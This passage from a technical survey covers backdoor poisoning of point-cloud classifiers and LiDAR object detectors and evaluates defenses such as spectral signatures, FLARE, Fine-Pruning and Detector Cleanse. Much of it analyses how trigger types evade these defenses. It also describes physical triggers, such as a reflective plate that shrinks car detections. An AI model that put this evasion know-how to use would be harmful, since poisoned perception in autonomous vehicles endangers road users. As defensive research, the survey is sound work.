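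For those networks, random sampling also restores much of the accuracy, so some of the improvement comes from the trigger being fragile. PointNet is the harder test, and the multi-step version was the only method that worked on it. It also raised PointNet's accuracy under the clean-label attack from 39.2% to 78.3%. On ShapeNet, a second collection of computer-drawn shapes, it raised accuracy under the ordinary attack from 10.0% to 88.9%.

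Li and colleagues report an accuracy of about 85% on untriggered objects with the multi-step version and 88.5% with the single-step version. PointNet normally reaches about 89% or 90%, so the multi-step version, which removes the sphere, lowers accuracy by about four or five percentage points. On a clean object, the deleted points come from the object itself. The multi-step version also needs 20 backward passes per input.

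PointCVaR cleans every input and doesn't raise an alarm. Comparing the labels before and after cleaning could provide one, as with restoration, but no error rates have been published for this. Li and colleagues showed that the tail risk of a noisy cloud is usually higher than that of its clean version, with *p*-values below 0.01 for every kind of noise. This comparison requires the clean version of the same object, which the operator doesn't have. If tail risk varies widely between clean objects, such as a chair and a plant, a single alarm threshold could work poorly even if every noisy cloud has a higher risk than its clean version.

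### When the trigger is not a region

Ning and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM finds a trigger by locating a small, unusual region that largely determines the prediction. An inserted ball is one such region. Its points, about 31 in total, together influence the prediction more than the rest of the object does, and deleting them restores the true label.

A rotation trigger can determine the label as completely as the ball can, but its influence is spread over all 1,024 points. If the total influence is the same, each point has about 1/33 as much as a point in the ball, or about 1/15 for SPBA, which moves 452 points. These points also carry the ordinary evidence for the object's shape, so their scores combine both effects.

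Such triggers should also survive PointCVaR, for the same reason they should survive CloudFort's cuts. PointCVaR treats the cloud as a clean object plus some extra points, and the 51 points it removes can include at most 11% of the points SPBA moved. The only backdoor trigger in its tests was a small sphere.

For moved points, saliency methods also estimate the wrong effect, that of removing a point rather than returning it to its original position, which the defender doesn't know. For a rotation, the defender could instead calculate how the loss changes when the whole object turns slightly, which adds up the small effects of all the points. This is a local version of the sweep over rotations, and nobody seems to have tested it as a detector.

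A trigger that shifts feature values can affect a small number of points that don't form a region. Ning and colleagues still reached a success rate of around 80% when they shifted the values of only 100 points, spread across the object. A saliency map that slides points toward the center is particularly unsuitable for finding such a trigger, because it changes the points' coordinates but not their shifted normals or intensities. The operator could instead compute gradients for the normals or intensities, but would then be looking for scattered points with a common shift, which are unlikely to form a visible cluster.

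A spectral trigger, however, can be local. On PointNet++, SPBA works nearly as well with one patch of 32 points, roughly the size of the inserted ball, as with its usual 16 patches. Saliency might expose the one-patch version, but an attacker has a reason to avoid it anyway, since it distorted the shape more on average than the 16-patch version.

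## Neuron activations and hidden features of poisoned models

Saliency methods can't locate a trigger that is spread over the whole object, but the trigger must still change the network's hidden features in order to change the label. Several defenses therefore compare these features across samples. Most of them need the training set, so they suit a developer who trained the network in-house. Researchers designed these methods for images, and the evidence on point clouds is limited to some plots, a pair of histograms and five detection rates.

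### Two reasons for one label

If an attacker has poisoned a network to classify chairs as toilets when a small ball is added, the network outputs "toilet" for genuine toilets because of their shape and for triggered chairs because of the ball. The hidden features of the two may still differ. In PointNet, a triggered chair keeps most of the pooled values it had without the ball, so its global feature should still resemble that of a chair.

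This difference tends to shrink toward the output. PointNet's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of 256 hidden values, and training pushes both kinds of sample toward values that give "toilet" a high score. Whether a defender sees two groups can therefore depend on which layer they examine.

Two attack papers plot such groups using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbors together. Gao and colleagues plotted the features of poisoned ModelNet10 training sets, with "table" as the target class. When they trained with outlier removal and random rotation, the samples with IRBA's local deformation formed a separate cluster, while those with a ball or a rotation as the trigger were hard to tell from clean ones. IRBA was also the only one of the three attacks that worked well on PointNet++ under this preprocessing, with a success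 rate of 96.6%, compared with 11.7% for the ball and 8.4% for the rotation.

Bian and colleagues found that iBA samples leave their source classes and form a new cluster only when the trigger is strong. The attack's intensity setting runs from 0 (the original shape) to 1 (the full autoencoder residue). At 0.2 or below, the trigger hardly changes the features, yet the attack still has what they call a considerable success rate. They expect weak versions of iBA to get past any defense that relies on poisoned samples forming a separate cluster.

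### Clustering and the spectral outlier score

Activation clustering, published in 2018, tries to separate poisoned training samples from clean ones. For each label, the developer records the last hidden layer's activations for all training samples with that label, reduces them to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means. Any set of points can be split in two, so the developer must then decide whether one cluster is poisoned. A simple rule is to suspect a cluster that is much smaller than the other.

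Spectral signatures, also from 2018, gives each sample a score instead. Let *h<sub>i</sub>* be the hidden feature vector of sample *i* among those with a given label, and *h̄* the average of these vectors. The differences *h<sub>i</sub>* − *h̄* form the rows of a matrix, and its top right singular vector *v* is the direction in which the samples vary most. The outlier score is

$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

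The developer removes the highest-scoring samples, usually 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrains the model.

A simplified case shows when this works. Suppose a share *p* of the samples with the target label is poisoned, and the centers of the two groups lie a distance *Δ* apart along *v*. If the samples lie close to their centers, the scores are about

$$\tau_{\text{poisoned}} = (1-p)^2\Delta^2, \qquad \tau_{\text{clean}} = p^2\Delta^2$$

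With *p* = 5%, a poisoned sample scores 361 times as high as a clean one. But *v* points from one group to the other only if the gap between them causes more variation than anything else in the class. If the ordinary samples have a standard deviation of *σ* in the direction where they vary most, this requires roughly

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta^2 > \sigma^2$$

For *p* = 5%, the groups must be more than 4.6*σ* apart. With fewer poisoned samples, the required gap is larger, so natural variety among toilets can hide a small group of triggered chairs.

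Too many poisoned samples cause the opposite problem. Feng and colleagues poison 10% of the ModelNet40 training set and use "chair" as the target class, so about 984 poisoned samples join at most 889 genuine chairs. Even though chair is the largest class in the data set, *p* is at least 52%. The genuine chairs then get the higher scores, so the developer would delete clean samples and keep the poisoned ones. The rule that suspects the smaller cluster fails in the same way.

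Activation clustering has a second check that doesn't depend on cluster size. The developer leaves one cluster out, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to label the omitted samples. The new network should label most genuine chairs as "chair" and assign triggered lamps and sofas to their true classes. This check requires another training run for each suspicious cluster. The cluster must also contain nearly all the poisoned samples, because the new network could learn the same backdoor from any left in the training data.

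### Inserted points and shifted normals

In the paper on their location search, Xiang and colleagues state that methods for removing poisoned training samples are not effective against inserted points. Their evidence is a single example, with no detection rate. They took a PointNet whose backdoor makes it classify chairs as toilets when the even sphere is added, and compared the next-to-last layer's features for poisoned samples and genuine toilets. The two groups overlapped in a two-dimensional projection.

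This shows that a backdoor can work without a visible gap at that layer, but it doesn't show that every filter fails. Groups that overlap in two dimensions may be separate in the full 256, and training has had the most opportunity to bring them together at the next-to-last layer. The attack also used only 15 poisoned samples among roughly 300 toilets (*p* ≈ 5%), while the pictures by Gao and colleagues come from much more heavily poisoned training sets.

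Xiang and colleagues found that eight poisoned samples were enough for success rates above 80% in the three attacks they checked. A filter that caught seven of 15 poisoned samples would therefore leave enough for a usable backdoor.

Ning and colleagues tested the spectral signatures defense against SRBA, their feature-shift attack, using PointNets trained on ModelNet10 and KITTI. They drew 3,000 clean and 500 poisoned samples from each data set and plotted histograms of the scores. The clean and poisoned scores showed no clear separation, and they concluded that the method can't defend against SRBA. They give no AUC or error rate.

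The choice of samples may have contributed to the failure. Every class in ModelNet10 has fewer than 1,000 objects, so the 3,000 clean samples must come from several classes. If the team computed one singular vector for all of them, it probably described the differences between beds, chairs and tables, which are likely to be larger than the effect of a shift in the normals. The original method avoids this by treating each label separately. A test restricted to samples labeled with the target class would be more informative. It would also help to test an inserted ball for comparison, as Ning and colleagues did with STRIP and Grad-CAM.

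### FLARE's detection rates

FLARE, a 2025 method described by Feng and colleagues, combines abnormal activations from all hidden layers. It selects the subspace in which the samples group most stably, splits them into two clusters, and flags the more stable one. FLARE probably flags this cluster because poisoned samples share a trigger and so produce similar abnormal activations, whereas clean samples have less in common. Using stability instead of size should also avoid errors when poisoned samples outnumber clean ones in the target class.

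Feng and colleagues ran FLARE on DGCNNs trained on ModelNet40 with 10% of the samples poisoned. They report the true positive rate, and the last column is calculated from that rate and the total of 984.

| Attack | Trigger | True positive rate, % | Poisoned samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA-O | rotation by 10° | 62.01 | 374 |
| PointBA-I | inserted ball | 56.93 | 424 |
| IRBA | local deformation | 47.97 | 512 |
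| IBAPC | spectral, whole shape | 38.01 | 610 |
| SPBA | spectral, patches | 29.78 | 691 |

Feng and colleagues give no false positive rate, which makes these figures hard to interpret. Flagging a random 48% of the training set would also catch about 48% of the poisoned samples, as FLARE does for IRBA. If FLARE wrongly flagged 10% of the 8,859 clean samples, only a quarter of its alarms for SPBA would be correct. If it flagged almost no clean samples, nearly every alarm would be correct, and the developer could tell from even a 30% detection rate that someone had tampered with the data.

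FLARE misses too many poisoned samples to clean the training set, whatever its false positive rate. It misses 691 SPBA samples, or 7% of the original training set, and SPBA still works on PointNet++ when the attacker poisons only 2.5%. It also misses 374 rotation samples, or 3.8% of the set. Nobody has reported retraining a network after this filtering, so the attacks' remaining success rates are unknown. The developer could use the flagged samples as a starting point, for example by comparing them with clean objects to identify the trigger and then searching the rest of the data for it.

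Rotation is the trigger that PointCRT detects worst and FLARE detects best. Corrupting the points seems to damage the rotation as much as the object, which leaves PointCRT little to detect. FLARE probably does better because it looks for a common pattern in the activations, and a rotation applies the same change to every poisoned object. IRBA and the spectral attacks move the points differently on each object, which would explain why FLARE detects them less often. However, FLARE's detection rate is only five percentage points higher for rotation than for the ball, and Feng and colleagues don't report how much the rates vary between training runs.

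The results for IBAPC and SPBA also assume that the defender has the poisoned training data. This would be unusual, because in both attacks the attacker controls the training, and someone who sells a finished network has no reason to supply the poisoned data with it. FLARE could help against these triggers if the attacker optimized them on a private network and then released a poisoned data set for others to use.

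### Removing silent neurons

Fine-Pruning, another image defense from 2018, changes the network instead of the data. It assumes that a backdoor partly relies on neurons that barely activate on clean inputs. The defender runs clean samples through the network, ranks the neurons of a late layer by average activation, and removes the least active first, stopping when accuracy starts to drop. A short round of training on clean data then restores the lost accuracy and may weaken what is left of the backdoor. This requires the weights and some clean samples but no poisoned ones, so a buyer could do it.

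There seems to be no published test of Fine-Pruning as a defense for point-cloud classifiers. The papers on IRBA, SPBA and SRBA test several other defenses. The paper on the inserted-point attack dismisses pruning without an experiment, on the grounds that it depends on how compact the network is. Some neurons can respond only to the trigger if the network has plenty to spare, but a compact network has to use the same neurons for the trigger and ordinary shapes.

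PointNet's structure suggests what a test might find. The natural candidates for pruning are the 1,024 columns of the global feature. A column is inactive on a clean object only if none of the object's 1,024 points activates it, so there may be few such columns. A backdoor triggered by an inserted ball could still depend on them, because the ball occupies a place where ordinary objects seldom have points. Pruning them would then remove the backdoor with little effect on clean objects. If the trigger is a rotation or deformation, a altered chair activates much the same columns as an ordinary chair, only to different degrees, so pruning probably can't remove the backdoor without making the model worse at recognizing chairs.

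An attacker who trains the network can also prepare for pruning. The Fine-Pruning paper describes an attacker who prunes the silent neurons, trains the backdoor into those that remain, and then restores the pruned neurons as decoys. The defender's final round of training on clean data is meant to counter this.

### Following a sample through the layers

Topological evolution dynamics (TED), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, uses the fact that a chair carrying a trigger still resembles other chairs in the network's early layers. The defender keeps clean reference samples of every class. For each new input, TED sorts these samples at each layer by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class.

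A genuine toilet might have the ranks 3, 2, 1 and 1 in four successive layers, because other toilets are close to it throughout. A chair with a ball might have 40, 35, 12 and 1, because its neighbors are chairs until the trigger takes effect. An outlier detector fitted to the rank lists of clean samples flags the second list. Ranks don't depend on the scale of the features, and clean and poisoned samples needn't be separate in any single layer. Unlike the training-set filters, TED can test inputs as they arrive.

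Nobody appears to have tested TED on point clouds either. In principle it suits triggers that move points, since the features of a rotated or warped chair should also start near those of other chairs. But before max pooling, PointNet's layers hold one row of features per point in an arbitrary order, so subtracting one cloud's rows from another's is meaningless. With both PointNet and DGCNN, the defender would first have to pool each layer's features into a fixed-length vector.

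Ordinary errors would cause false alarms, because a clean chair that the network mistakes for a toilet also moves from one group of neighbors to the other. Commonly used networks mislabel around one in ten ModelNet40 objects. These alarms are not evidence of a backdoor, though an operator may not mind them because the label is wrong in both cases.

### Subclusters in a poisoned autoencoder

*Information Blackhole* (September 2026) provides the most detailed look at the hidden features of poisoned point clouds, though it studies autoencoders instead of classifiers. It describes backdoors that make an autoencoder rebuild any triggered object as a shape the attacker chooses, such as a monitor. The main experiments use FoldingNet, a folding autoencoder like the one behind iBA. FoldingNet compresses each point cloud into a latent code. The attacker poisons 10% of the training samples.

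In t-SNE plots of the latent codes, the poisoned samples did not form one uniform group. They formed subclusters by source class, so triggered chairs lay near other triggered chairs. The paper models the code of a triggered object as a sum,

$$z = z_{\text{target}} + a_C + \varepsilon$$

where *z*<sub>target</sub> encodes the attacker's shape, *a<sub>C</sub>* is an offset that depends on the source class *C*, and *ε* is noise. For the attacker, *a<sub>C</sub>* is a nuisance because it pulls the output back toward the original object.

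The codes of samples with an inserted ball lay clearly apart from those of clean samples, whereas the codes of IRBA samples lay inside or close to the clean regions. IRBA was also the weaker attack. On ModelNet10, its output had a Chamfer distance of 0.0044 from the attacker's shape, compared with 0.0015 for the ball.

The paper proposes that the attacker regularize the latent codes during training. An extra loss subtracts the average from the poisoned codes and pushes them toward a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, whose width adapts to the codes. Separate offsets for chairs, beds and sofas don't fit that shape, so the loss suppresses them. With IRBA, the distance to the attacker's shape fell to 0.0034 on ModelNet10, and from 0.0221 to 0.0138 on ShapeNetPart. For the ball, a plot shows a more compact poisoned cluster with weaker divisions by source class.

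To measure the change, the paper ranks the distances between class centers for clean codes and for poisoned codes, then correlates the two rankings. A high correlation means the poisoned codes preserve the arrangement of the clean classes. Regularization lowered the correlation in most settings but left it nearly unchanged for IRBA on ModelNet10.

The paper suggests that this latent structure could help in auditing reconstruction networks, but it doesn't test a detector. Detection by splitting the codes into two clusters should become easier for a trigger like the ball, because a compact group that already lies apart is less likely to break up by source class. TED relies on traces of the source class, so it might lose part of its signal, although the earlier layers could still contain those traces. For IRBA the effect is harder to predict, because the loss doesn't push the poisoned codes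 away from the clean ones. The correlation can't serve as a detector by itself, because computing it requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to classifiers. *Information Blackhole* argues that a classifier learns clean and poisoned data as separate distributions, while an autoencoder mixes them in a single distribution. The overlapping features in the chair-to-toilet PointNet and the weak versions of iBA suggest that classifiers don't always separate the two.

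A developer who has the autoencoder's training pairs can detect the poisoning without hidden features, by comparing each input with its desired output. In a clean pair, the two are the same object, whereas in a poisoned pair a triggered chair is matched with a monitor. Latent codes are more useful to someone who downloads the finished network and can run clean objects through it. That person can check whether a new input's latent code falls outside the region occupied by the codes of clean objects. Judging by the plots, this check would be promising for an inserted ball and much less so for IRBA.

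## Detecting backdoors in LiDAR object detectors

A LiDAR object detector receives a whole driving scan of around 100,000 points and has to find the objects in it, whereas a point-cloud classifier receives a single object already cut out of its surroundings. For each object it finds, the detector outputs a three-dimensional box with a position, size, heading, class and confidence score. Many detectors sort the points into a grid of cubes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars) and run a convolutional network over the grid. The network proposes many overlapping boxes, and a final step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps only the most confident box in each overlapping group.

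As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a method for detecting backdoors in LiDAR object detectors. Several groups have attacked these detectors, and one tested a countermeasure during training. The assessments below of whether classifier defenses would also work for detectors are therefore based on analysis, except where an experiment is cited.

### Boxes instead of one label

Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, planted backdoors with four goals in image detectors. The trigger made a false object appear, changed the class of a nearby object, changed the class of every object in the picture, or made an object vanish. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, also planted LiDAR backdoors that shrink an object's box. Each goal requires a different check:

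| Effect of the trigger | What a trigger search must count | What a runtime test can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Object changes class | a box in the same place with another class | the box's class |
| Object vanishes | no confident box in its place | nothing, until the box returns |
| Box changes size | a box with the right class and the wrong size | the box's dimensions |
| False object appears | a box where there is no object | the false box |

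The location search for classifiers counts changed labels, so it would miss a car whose box shrinks but keeps the label "car". A detector version must first pair each output box with a real object. The usual measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover.

PointCRT, which records how much corruption it takes to change a label, would need to pair each object's box in the original scan with its box in each corrupted copy, but an object that the backdoor hides has no box in the original scan. The operator could instead look for confident boxes that appear only after corruption, but clean detectors also miss objects and find them again when the points shift slightly. CloudFort, which takes votes over partly deleted clouds, has the same pairing problem because it assumes one decision per object, as Parsons and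 Li point out.

Critical-point and saliency methods explain a particular score, but an object that has vanished from the detector's output has no final score to explain. The operator could use the low-scoring candidate boxes from before non-maximum suppression (NMS), but would need a camera or a person to show where the object is.

### Coordinates that move with the object

ModelNet40 objects are centered and mostly share a pose, so a ball at (0.5, 0.3, 0.7) is in the same place relative to nearly every chair. In a driving scan, coordinates are measured from the sensor, so the same numbers might describe a point on one car's roof and a point in the road behind another.

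The defender can restore a common frame by using the boxes. If object *i* has its center at *b<sub>i</sub>* and its heading is *ψ<sub>i</sub>*, a location *c* in the object's own frame corresponds to

$$p_i(c) = b_i + R(\psi_i)\,c$$

in the scan, where *R* is a rotation around the vertical axis. Attackers place their triggers in much the same way. A convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere on its grid, so a backdoor learned on one car should also work on a car elsewhere in the scene. This frame is less useful for a trigger that affects every object at once, because its position relative to any one of them may not matter.

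Rotating the input is a less useful corruption test for LiDAR detectors than for classifiers. Rotating a classifier's input moves an inserted ball away from its training position, but rotating a whole scan around the sensor turns the car and the ball together, so the ball stays in its usual place on the roof. To move the ball relative to the bounding box, the operator would have to rotate the points inside each box while keeping the box's frame fixed. A small rotation around the vertical axis, which works as a trigger for classifiers, would be a poor trigger for a detector because cars already appear at every heading.

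### Fewer points at a distance

A scanner sends out beams at fixed angles, so an object twice as far away returns about a quarter as many points. Chaturvedi and colleagues model this for a flat trigger of width *w* and height *h* at distance *d* by giving it a grid of

$$n_y = \max\!\left(m,\frac{s\,w}{d}\right), \qquad n_z = \max\!\left(m,\frac{s\,h}{d}\right)$$

points, where *s* depends on the sensor's resolution and *m* is a minimum. Without this adjustment in the poisoned training data, their attack's success rate fell from 80% to 30% at medium distance and from 100% to 69% at both close and far range.

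A location search should therefore insert a small object with a realistic number of points for its distance, instead of a single point. It should also remove the points behind the object, since the object would block those beams.

The same corruption also affects near and far objects very differently. Removing 20% of the points hardly affects a nearby car with a thousand points, but it may erase the shape of a distant pedestrian with ten. An operator would have to compare an object's response with those of clean objects of the same class at a similar distance. Running PointCRT's 66 evaluations on every scan from a sensor that makes ten scans per second would take 660 detector runs per second, although each run covers every object in the scene.

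### Gradients through a grid

Some detectors record only whether each grid cell contains points. The input therefore changes only when a point crosses a cell boundary, and then it changes abruptly, so gradient descent on the point coordinates has no usable gradient.

Grouping points into pillars blocks gradients only partly. PointPillars, a widely used detector, runs a small PointNet on the points in each pillar and keeps the largest value of each feature. The coordinates of points inside a pillar can therefore have gradients, but the assignment of points to pillars has none. Each occupied pillar has its own critical points, which supply these largest values but don't show which pillars produced a box.

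Parsons and Li optimize their trigger on 3DSSD, a detector that reads points directly, and rely on the trigger also working on the victim detector. A defender can't use a substitute network this way, because the substitute doesn't contain the backdoor.

Defenders with access to the weights can use the other method. *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the abrupt cell calculation with a smooth approximation that has gradients.

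They also computed the gradient of the detector's confidence with respect to each cell for PIXOR, which takes a grid of occupied and empty cells as input. On a backdoored PIXOR, the cells at the trigger's position had strongly negative gradients, so an object there makes the detector less confident about the car. This is the closest published counterpart to critical-point analysis, but it covers only one vehicle and doesn't include a clean detector for comparison. Unlike a missing point, an empty cell has a gradient, so a defender could average these gradients over clean cars and look for a position where an added object would hide most of the cars from the detector.

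### What a trigger search for each object would need

No trigger inversion method for LiDAR detectors seems to have been published. Parsons and Li decided against trying it because Neural Cleanse assumes a small, bounded input space and one trigger per class. Both objections apply to a search over the whole scene, but a search in each object's own coordinate frame needs to cover only a few meters, and the table of effects defines success for each box.

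Let *E<sub>i</sub>* be the chosen effect on object *i*, for example that no box with confidence above 0.5 overlaps it sufficiently. With *O<sub>i</sub>* for the object's points, *X<sub>i</sub>* for its scan and *V<sub>i</sub>(c)* for a simulated ball at *p<sub>i</sub>(c)*, the defender would solve

$$\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(p_i(c),O_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[E_i(X_i \cup V_i(c))\big] \ge \pi$$

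after removing the points that the ball would hide.

A sphere is a reasonable first guess for the trigger's shape. Zhang and colleagues trained PIXOR with a sphere of radius 0.4 m on car roofs. The network then missed 92% of cars carrying the sphere and 89% of those carrying a cylinder, but only 52% of those carrying a cube with 0.4 m sides. The cube's size probably matters more than its shape, since it is half as wide as the sphere. A network trained with the cube missed 91% of cars carrying the sphere but only 68% of those carrying the cube. Moving the sphere by up to 0.3 m lowered the attack's success rate only slightly.

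This tolerance makes a search without gradients practical. A grid with 0.3 m spacing over a volume of 6 by 4 by 3 m has 3,234 locations, and every point between them is within 0.26 m of the nearest one. Testing every location on ten cars takes 32,340 detector runs, or about 11 minutes at 50 runs per second. The defender would repeat this for each source class and a few ball sizes, and could check for all four effects in the same runs.

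Interpreting the result is harder. A detector for KITTI usually has three classes (car, pedestrian and cyclist), so the statistical test for classifiers would have at most two scores from which to estimate its null distribution. Even a clean detector may miss a pedestrian who is close to a large object. The best comparison would be a trusted detector with the same architecture, such as the public version from which the suspect one was fine-tuned. A ball that hides cars from the suspect detector but not from the trusted one would be good evidence of a backdoor.

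The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes ODSCAN, a method for image object detectors that searches for a trigger patch for each pair of victim and target classes. ODSCAN assumes the trigger is a patch because an attacker can physically attach a patch to an object but would find it difficult to alter the whole scene. The same reasoning applies to LiDAR, but the method's pixel patches don't carry over because point clouds have no pixels.

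Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, avoid searching for a trigger altogether. Their method, DistScan, runs clean images through an image detector and counts the classes of the boxes it proposes before NMS. It then compares the resulting shares *B* with the class shares *R* in the training data, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ:

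$$D = \mathrm{JS}(B \,\Vert\, R)$$

A large *D* suggests a backdoor. In tests on 288 image detectors, with attacks that affect whole scenes, DistScan averaged 96.99% accuracy using the best threshold for each comparison. LiDAR detectors also propose boxes before NMS, but a detector with three classes gives much less information than the image detectors, which had 20 or 80. A detector that finds only vehicles gives none, because every proposed box has the same class.

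### What the LiDAR attack papers tested

Zhang and colleagues ran the only defense experiment for the LiDAR attacks described here. Their attack hides a car from the detector when a common object, such as a cargo bag, is on its roof. As a defense, they added as many training scans as there were poisoned ones. In the added scans, every vehicle has an object on its roof and a correct bounding box.

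| Objects in the added scans | Cars hidden by the cargo bag, % |
|---|---|
| No added scans | 94 |
| Spheres, cylinders and cuboids of random size and position | 77 |
| Cuboids only, in three random sizes | 72 |

Even when the defender guessed the trigger's general shape, the attack hid nearly three quarters of the cars. The network may have learned to treat the bag in its usual position as an exception to the added examples. Adding more scans might have worked better, but Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the number or report how the added scans affected detection of ordinary cars.

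They also suggest combining LiDAR with other sensors. Chaturvedi and colleagues show that this doesn't help if a single poisoned network combines the sensors' data. Their trigger is a small plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window and coated with titanium dioxide, which reflects laser light strongly. In physical tests, it had a 95.91% success rate on MVX-Net, which uses both camera and LiDAR, even though the camera images in the poisoned training data were unaltered. This rate measures how much the boxes shrink, so it isn't comparable with the share of hidden cars. *BadFusion* (2024) describes the reverse attack, in which a trigger in the camera image changes the 3D detections. No test of the point cloud alone can find that trigger. A separate camera detector with trusted training data would be a better safeguard against a poisoned LiDAR detector.

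Chaturvedi and colleagues tested no defenses, although they call for ones that consider materials. They re-implemented the roof attack and the attack from *BadLiDet* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2023), but compared only how well the attacks worked. In another experiment, they omitted the simulated reflection intensity from the poisoned training data, and the attack's success rate on MVX-Net fell only to 81.63%. Defenders may therefore not be able to remove the backdoor by ignoring intensity, because the plate also adds points where car windows return few.

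*Mirage*, the 2026 attack by Parsons and Li, makes a detector classify pedestrians and cyclists as cars. The attacker adds a ball of points to cars in the training scans and leaves all labels correct. Poisoning 16 of 3,260 scans (0.5%) made PointPillars misclassify 73% of the triggered pedestrians and cyclists. Another 26% went undetected, with no car detected in their place. These figures use a low confidence threshold of 0.1.

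Parsons and Li argue that existing defenses would work poorly, but they did not test any. Methods that cluster hidden features need one feature vector per sample, and it is unclear whether the sample should be a scan, an object or a candidate box. A developer could search the training scans for compact, very bright groups of points, but road signs produce these too.

*Mirage* also leaves open how much of its attack's effect comes from the backdoor. The attack adds 1,000 points in a ball about 1 m in radius, centered on the pedestrian, which might confuse a clean detector as well. An unoptimized ball, tested on a detector poisoned with it, disrupted every detection, but *Mirage* reports no results for either ball on a clean detector. Chan and colleagues tested their object-vanishing trigger for images on clean detectors, where fewer than 5% of objects vanished. Evaluating a defense against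 *Mirage* would require the same test, because filtering the training data can't remove a weakness that exists without poisoning.

On untriggered scans, the poisoned PointPillars also scored 6.1 points lower than the original in mean average precision, the standard measure of detection quality. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to fine-tuning because the detector with the unoptimized ball lost 7.7 points. But that detector was also trained on poisoned data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of poisoning. A developer who compared the model before and after fine-tuning would notice the drop but might not suspect an attack.

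### Detector Cleanse

Detector Cleanse, which Chan and colleagues introduced with their attacks, is a runtime test for image detectors that builds on STRIP. It works on each predicted box:

1. Take 100 image regions from clean objects.
2. Blend each region into the box and record the detector's class probabilities.
3. Average the entropy of the 100 predictions.
4. Flag the image if the average lies outside the interval from *m* − *Δ* to *m* + *Δ*, where *m* is the typical entropy of clean boxes.

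As with STRIP, a trigger that creates or relabels an object makes the entropy too low. A trigger that hides an object weakens the evidence for the object's class, so the entropy of the remaining low-confidence box is too high. The flagged box also shows roughly where the trigger is.

Chan and colleagues tested 500 clean and 500 poisoned images on Faster R-CNN, a common image detector. Their reported error rates and accuracy add up to 100%, so the error rates must be shares of all 1,000 images. The table converts them to shares of the poisoned and clean images, for *Δ* = 0.3.

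| Trigger's effect | Accuracy, % | Poisoned images missed, % | Clean images flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| False object appears | 91.0 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Nearby object changes class | 88.6 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Object vanishes | 87.3 | 15.4 | 10.0 |

Detector Cleanse was 82.6% accurate when one trigger changed the class of every object. An adapted version of STRIP did worse, missing at least 30% of poisoned images at a false alarm rate of 5%. Detector Cleanse would still raise about one false alarm per second on a vehicle that processes ten images per second.

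In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize Detector Cleanse for requiring detailed knowledge of the attack. This criticism seems overstated, because Detector Cleanse's published rule uses one interval for all four attack goals and sets it from clean objects. Zhang and Wang's team proposes TRACE, which blends different backgrounds into the image and measures how much each object's confidence varies. If a trigger has created a false object, that object's confidence is unusually steady. Objects hidden by a trigger have no confidence to measure, so TRACE adds new foreground objects and checks whether the other detections become less consistent.

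Nobody appears to have adapted Detector Cleanse or TRACE to LiDAR. Point clouds can't be blended like pixels, so a LiDAR version of Detector Cleanse would have to fill each box with extra points from clean objects, matched to the box's distance from the sensor. Adding a pedestrian's points to a car may still leave an obvious car, so clean boxes could also have low entropy. TRACE might be easier to adapt, because a box separates an object from its background more cleanly in three dimensions than in an image. The operator could copy the points in a box into other scans at the same distance and check whether the detector's confidence stays unusually steady. This wouldn't work for an object that the trigger has hidden, because the detector outputs no box to copy points from.
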